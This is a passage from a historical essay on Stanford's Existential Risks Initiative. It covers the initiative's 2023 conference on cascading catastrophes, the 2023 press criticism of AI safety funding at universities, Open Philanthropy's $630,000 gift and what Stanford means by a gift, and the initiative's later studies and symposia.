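As MATS grew into an independent programme focused only on AI, SERI turned to the question of how different catastrophes might make one another worse. This was the theme of its third annual conference, which it ran with CISAC from 20 to 22 April 2023.

The first two conferences had been online. This one took place at Stanford, with a broadcast for remote participants. Attendance was free, but SERI did not pay for travel. There were five keynote speakers and more than 40 other speakers and panellists. The keynote speakers were Luby and Edwards; Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works to reduce the threat from weapons of mass destruction; Luke Kemp, who studies the collapse of past civilisations at Cambridge; and Daniel Deudney, a political scientist who has written about the dangers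 of expanding into space. The year before, SERI had advertised William MacAskill and Sam Bankman-Fried, two of the best-known figures in effective altruism, as speakers.

### How catastrophes might combine

Florian Jehn of ALLFED, a non-profit that plans how to feed people after a global disaster, gave one of the clearer examples of how risks interact. Governments now try to cut nitrogen pollution from fertiliser and to limit global warming. After a nuclear war, smoke would block sunlight and lower temperatures, crops would fail, and farmers might have no artificial fertiliser. Extra nitrogen in the environment could then help the survivors, and earlier success against climate change could make the cooling worse. Edwards described this as a paradox in CISAC's *Navigating the Complexities of Existential Risk*, an interview with four SERI scholars about the conference. The example shows that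 a policy against one threat can affect another, though it is hardly a reason to pollute, since the benefit would come only after a nuclear war.

In his own paper, Edwards asked whether climate change was ungovernable. He argued that major emitters had already reversed some of their climate policies and would probably do so again, and that AI and social media were amplifying climate denial. He concluded that existing institutions would probably fail to prevent catastrophic warming. AI matters in this argument because it makes another threat worse, which fits the views he gave the Washington Post that summer.

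In *The Emergence of a Cascading X-Risks Paradigm Steeped in Transdisciplinarity* (2023), SERI research scholar Trond Arne Undheim drew a more general conclusion from the conference. He argued that several "merely" catastrophic risks could combine to endanger the foundations of human society. If he is right, the distinction between global catastrophic and existential risks matters less in practice. People might recover from a severe pandemic alone, but perhaps not if it also set off a famine and a nuclear war.

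This is plausible but easy to take too far. Almost any disaster becomes an extinction scenario if one adds enough further disasters. Each addition makes the whole chain less likely, slightly if the disasters cause one another and greatly if they are independent. The hard part is estimating how much one catastrophe raises the chance of the next. Undheim acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to reduce the danger from such cascades.

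### An answer to critics of the field

SERI also wanted the conference to answer critics who said existential risk research had narrow philosophical and methodological foundations. Dan Zimmer, another SERI scholar, told CISAC that worry about AI as an existential risk first became prominent in the 1990s among futurists and transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome the limits of human biology. SERI therefore invited papers from a wider range of disciplines and institutions than usual.

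Zimmer's reasons were partly political. He said that twentieth-century attempts to save humankind had turned disturbingly easily into excuses for excluding or even exterminating some people. He did not want to leave such choices to a "small, homogenous group of self-appointed specialists", who might mistake the end of their own way of life for the end of the world. He thought serious disagreement would protect the field from groupthink.

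The most prominent critic to speak was probably Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to work on existential risk and is now one of the fiercest opponents of longtermism. Torres spoke about who might deliberately try to kill everyone, a traditional topic in the field. One example was Shoko Asahara, the leader of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, who hoped to provoke a nuclear war that only a faithful few would survive. Torres argued that a few people do want mass death and that dangerous technologies may one day let them cause it on a global scale. Most existential risk researchers could accept this. SERI was willing to give a critic a platform, but the talk, at least as Edwards summarised it, did little to challenge the field's foundations. SERI had also promised discussions of the ethics of "radical longtermism", though no paper in the published proceedings has longtermism in its title.

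*Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades* (Zimmer, Undheim and Edwards, 2023) collected 19 of the papers that September, plus an introduction and a conclusion. The papers covered history, psychology, aesthetics and political science as well as particular threats. Two authors proposed an international panel on global catastrophic risks, which would publish expert reports without necessarily seeking consensus. Only two of the 19 titles mention AI. One of those papers, by Ondrej Bohdal and colleagues, was about biased predictions, which can get worse when developers train new models on biased older ones. Critics soon accused the AI safety movement of neglecting this kind of present-day harm.

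### The Washington Post article

In July 2023 the Washington Post published a critical article about AI safety at universities, which the Anchorage Daily News reprinted. The article reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a pipeline of people to fight "rogue AI", including think tanks, prizes, research and scholarships. AI safety groups had appeared on about 20 campuses in the previous year and a half, many of them led by students with Open Philanthropy fellowships. A fellowship could pay a student leader up to $80,000 a year, plus $14,500 towards health insurance, and a group's yearly budget could reach $100,000.

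According to the article, SERI supported student research in AI safety, hosted an annual conference and sponsored a student group. The reporter wrote much more about Stanford AI Alignment, a group Gabriel Mukobi had helped organise as a student. When he announced it, Mukobi wrote that the group would recruit widely, "funnel" the most promising students towards careers in the field and avoid targeted outreach to "unaligned AI professors". About 100 students had completed its discussion courses.

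The description of SERI was too narrow, because SERI also worked on pandemics, nuclear war and climate change, and AI had been a small part of its conference three months earlier. But by then Open Philanthropy had committed far more money to MATS, which carried SERI's name, than to SERI itself, so anyone looking at the grants could reasonably have concluded that SERI was mainly an AI project.

Critics quoted in the article called the AI safety movement unscientific and said that its claims could sound closer to religion than research. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, said, "The conversation is just hijacked." She and other AI ethicists argued that talk of extinction distracted from existing harms, such as racist algorithms that decide who gets a mortgage and AI companies using artists' work without paying them. The investor Marc Andreessen, by contrast, objected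 that the fears were hype that would slow down a useful technology.

### Edwards and Luby on AI

SERI's two directors disagreed about AI. When they began planning their course, Edwards expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, which he considered "ultraserious". Some students were more concerned that AI could become as intelligent as people and destroy humanity. Asked whether AI could take over all the computers it would need to end humanity, he said, "Not happening." He thought there were too many "humans in the loop" and that this would remain true for 20 or 30 years.

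His argument depends on people continuing to check what the machines do. That is partly a choice, and a government or company that wants to save time or money could remove those checks much sooner. His argument also covers only one route to catastrophe. Edwards still thought climate change was the bigger threat, but ChatGPT and the rapid releases that followed had convinced him that there should be room to think about AI safety.

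Edwards also worried about how people in the movement did research. He had found that online forums worked as a form of peer review, with authors revising their posts in response to comments. He liked how readable the posts were but thought this process lacked the precision of expert review. "There's a kind of alternate universe where the academic world is being cut out," he said. This criticism probably applied to some of SERI's own work, since several 2021 EA Forum posts seem to have come from its summer fellowship. The 2023 proceedings, which Edwards co-edited, gave researchers a more conventional place to publish.

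Luby seemed to find the arguments about rogue AI persuasive. He had changed the order of his AI lessons to help students see the imminent risks, and he said nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns. He and Edwards could still agree on what to teach. Edwards was pleased that a new postdoctoral fellow, rather than students or outside experts, would soon teach a class on alignment in the computer science department. The fellow was probably Max Lamparth, whom Stanford Brainstorm's *People* describes as a postdoctoral fellow at SERI, CISAC and the Stanford Center for AI Safety.

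### Open Philanthropy's reply

Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told the Post that harms such as algorithmic racism deserved a robust response. He argued that these harms and the larger risks came from the same basic problem of AI systems not behaving as their programmers intended. Open Philanthropy had concentrated on the larger risks because others were neglecting them, partly since they seemed speculative. He compared this focus to its work on pandemics before COVID-19.

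Open Philanthropy also replied through a staff member's online comment. It accepted "nearly half a billion dollars" as a fair figure for its total spending on AI over eight years, but said that under 5 per cent of it had gone to student activities such as groups and courses. The $80,000 was a full-time rate for someone who took a year off to organise in an expensive city, and most organisers received much less. One American organiser had shared a typical group's budget of roughly $7,500, which included $2,800 for food at events, $1,500 for books and $3,000 for an annual retreat.

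Without the correction, a reader could easily have thought that most of the half billion went to campuses. Five per cent of it is $25 million at most. But student groups are cheap to fund, so their share of the spending is a poor measure of their influence. With $25 million, Open Philanthropy could have paid for more than 3,000 annual budgets of $7,500, though it also had to pay organisers.

Levine's argument about a common cause works better for some harms than for others. A lender may not want its algorithm to discriminate by race, and better methods for controlling AI systems could help prevent that. But companies that train models on artists' work without paying for it generally do so deliberately, and the artists will still have a complaint even if the models behave exactly as intended.

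Two problems can also share a cause and still compete for money and attention. In its online reply, Open Philanthropy pointed out that people don't regard future sea level rise as a distraction from the extreme weather that climate change already causes. The comparison is only partly convincing, because cutting emissions helps with both, whereas research on preventing an AI takeover may do little for someone refused a mortgage by a biased algorithm. Gebru's claim needs evidence too. The Post gave no figures showing that money or attention had moved from present harms to existential risk, and interest in both may have been growing.

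### The gift of $630,000

Open Philanthropy later recommended a gift of $630,000 to SERI for general support. Copies of the funder's grants database date the award to November 2023, but neither Open Philanthropy's two-sentence write-up nor the nearly identical entry from Good Ventures gives a date. Open Philanthropy did not name a grant investigator this time, or mention Luby, Edwards, their course or students.

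The gift was 42 per cent of the size of the January 2021 grant, which provided $750,000 a year for two years. Open Philanthropy did not say how long the gift was meant to last. If the gift was for one year, SERI's annual funding fell by 16 per cent, but if it was for two years, the annual amount fell by 58 per cent, to $315,000. There may also have been a gap in funding of about ten months before the gift, since the earlier grant's two years would have ended around January 2023, though SERI may have spent the money more slowly than planned.

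Open Philanthropy listed particular uses for the money it gave in 2021, but none for the 2023 gift. The looser conditions suggest some trust in SERI's directors and would have helped SERI pay for work outside student education, such as conferences for scholars.

Open Philanthropy filed the 2021 grant under global catastrophic risks in general and the 2023 gift under capacity building, its term for funding the growth of the community that works on a problem. The 2021 grant already included career development, which fits that description, so the new category probably doesn't mean that Open Philanthropy wanted something new from SERI.

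The gift came four months after the Post's article. Neither Open Philanthropy nor SERI has connected the two, and the timing alone doesn't show that the article affected the award.

### What Stanford means by a gift

Open Philanthropy had called its earlier awards "grants". At Stanford, whether an award is a gift or a grant can affect what the recipient owes the funder. Stanford University's *Gift vs. Sponsored Projects and Distinctions from Other Forms of Funding* (1979, last revised in 2022) classifies a grant as a type of sponsored project, for which the university and the funder sign a formal agreement. The agreement usually includes a statement of work, an itemised budget, regular financial reports and a duty to return unspent money, and it usually settles who owns any equipment, data or inventions.

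A donor expects nothing significant in return for a gift except recognition and the use of the money for any purpose they specify. They can ask for progress reports and summaries of spending, but Stanford owes no "deliverables". Stanford charges sponsored projects its full rate for indirect costs, such as administration, unless it agrees to waive them. It takes a separate infrastructure charge from gifts, so SERI probably had somewhat less than $630,000 to spend.

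Stanford University's *Gift Acceptance and Processing* (2021) also states that when a donor lets one part of the university use a gift broadly, that unit can treat the money as unrestricted, but the central administration treats it as restricted. If Stanford handled the 2023 award this way, SERI could choose how to spend it, but the university could not simply move it to another department.

However, Open Philanthropy may not have used "gift" in Stanford's sense. The university notes that donors sometimes write "grant" when they mean a gift, and "gift" when they mean a grant. Stanford may have processed the 2021 grant as a gift, since the write-up described what Luby and Edwards planned to do rather than anything they had to deliver. The lack of named purposes is better evidence that the conditions changed than the word "gift" is.

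### Research and shorter events

SERI's main research project in this period, the *Stanford Cascading Risk Study*, was about the theme of its 2023 conference. Luby was the principal investigator and Undheim ran the study day to day. They asked people in a survey how they saw various risks and how one disaster might lead to another. Participants could also volunteer for a three-hour focus group that included a custom board game.

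The researchers wrote five scenarios, set mostly between now and 2075, to prompt discussion. In one, a war that begins in 2055 leads to nuclear winter and financial collapse. In another, synthetic compounds leak from laboratories in 2047 and 2067 and damage photosynthesis and drinking water. The other three are about ecological collapse, a disaster involving a new energy technology, and AI systems that become unstoppable only because some social groups finance them and support their aims. The AI scenario is closer to Edwards's emphasis on the people around AI than to the usual story of a machine that escapes everyone's control.

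The survey is a good way to collect ideas but a poor way to estimate probabilities, because people who already worry about extinction were probably much more likely to respond. SERI invited futurists, activists, students, executives and many others to volunteer, and offered those who left an email address early access to the scenarios and a chance to appear on Undheim's podcast.

*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* (Undheim and Ahmad, 2024) takes a more formal approach. It matches 19 indicators of growth or decline to the five scenarios, projects the economic effects to 2075, and then recombines the indicators to show what might happen if several disasters occurred in the same fifty years. A model like this usefully makes its assumptions explicit, but there is very little past data to show whether the sizes it assumes for unprecedented shocks are realistic.

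SERI held another conference in 2024 and lists its proceedings on its website. It then switched to one-day symposia. The first, on 4 April 2025, was about how global challenges interact with the policies meant to reduce them, according to CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2025*. *Register for the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium* announced free admission, in-person places for the first 180 people and a live stream for everyone else.

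The second, on 3 April 2026, was about emerging technologies. CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium 2026* lists 18 speakers, eight of them from Stanford. Stuart Russell and Rose Gottemoeller, both guests at the first conference in 2021, returned. Colin Kahl, the former CISAC co-director who had gone to the Defense Department, was back at Stanford and spoke about AI and geopolitics. Two sessions covered defence against biological threats, one of them with speakers from organisations that work on practical protection. Most of the programme was about security policy and technology, whereas the 2023 conference had also included aesthetics and moral philosophy.

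Students also took part in the symposium, which had a poster session and tables for student clubs. *2026 Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium* advertised a chance to see student research "for the first time".

A one-day event with mostly local speakers presumably costs less than a three-day conference, but no public source links the change to funding. SERI may have found that experts were more willing to give up one day than three.

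### Leadership and funding now

Luby and Edwards still lead SERI. In October 2026, Stanford Center for AI Safety's *Our People* listed both as SERI's co-directors and as the centre's affiliated faculty. Students had organised SERI's first conference almost entirely by themselves, but by 2023 research scholars such as Undheim and Zimmer were editing the proceedings and running studies. This is closer to what Founders Pledge had hoped for when it asked donors to fund a postdoctoral researcher.

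It is less clear who pays for SERI. On 17 November 2025, the day before it became Coefficient Giving, Open Philanthropy listed two awards to SERI, the $1.5 million grant and the $630,000 gift, and nothing after 2023. The list is incomplete, since it leaves out the first $250,000, which went to "Stanford University", and the money for copies of *The Precipice*. A later award for SERI could also have gone to CISAC or BERI.

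If the gift was the funder's last payment to SERI and has had to last since November 2023, it has provided roughly $200,000 a year. Founders Pledge was trying to raise that amount in 2021 for one postdoctoral post and part of Edwards's salary.
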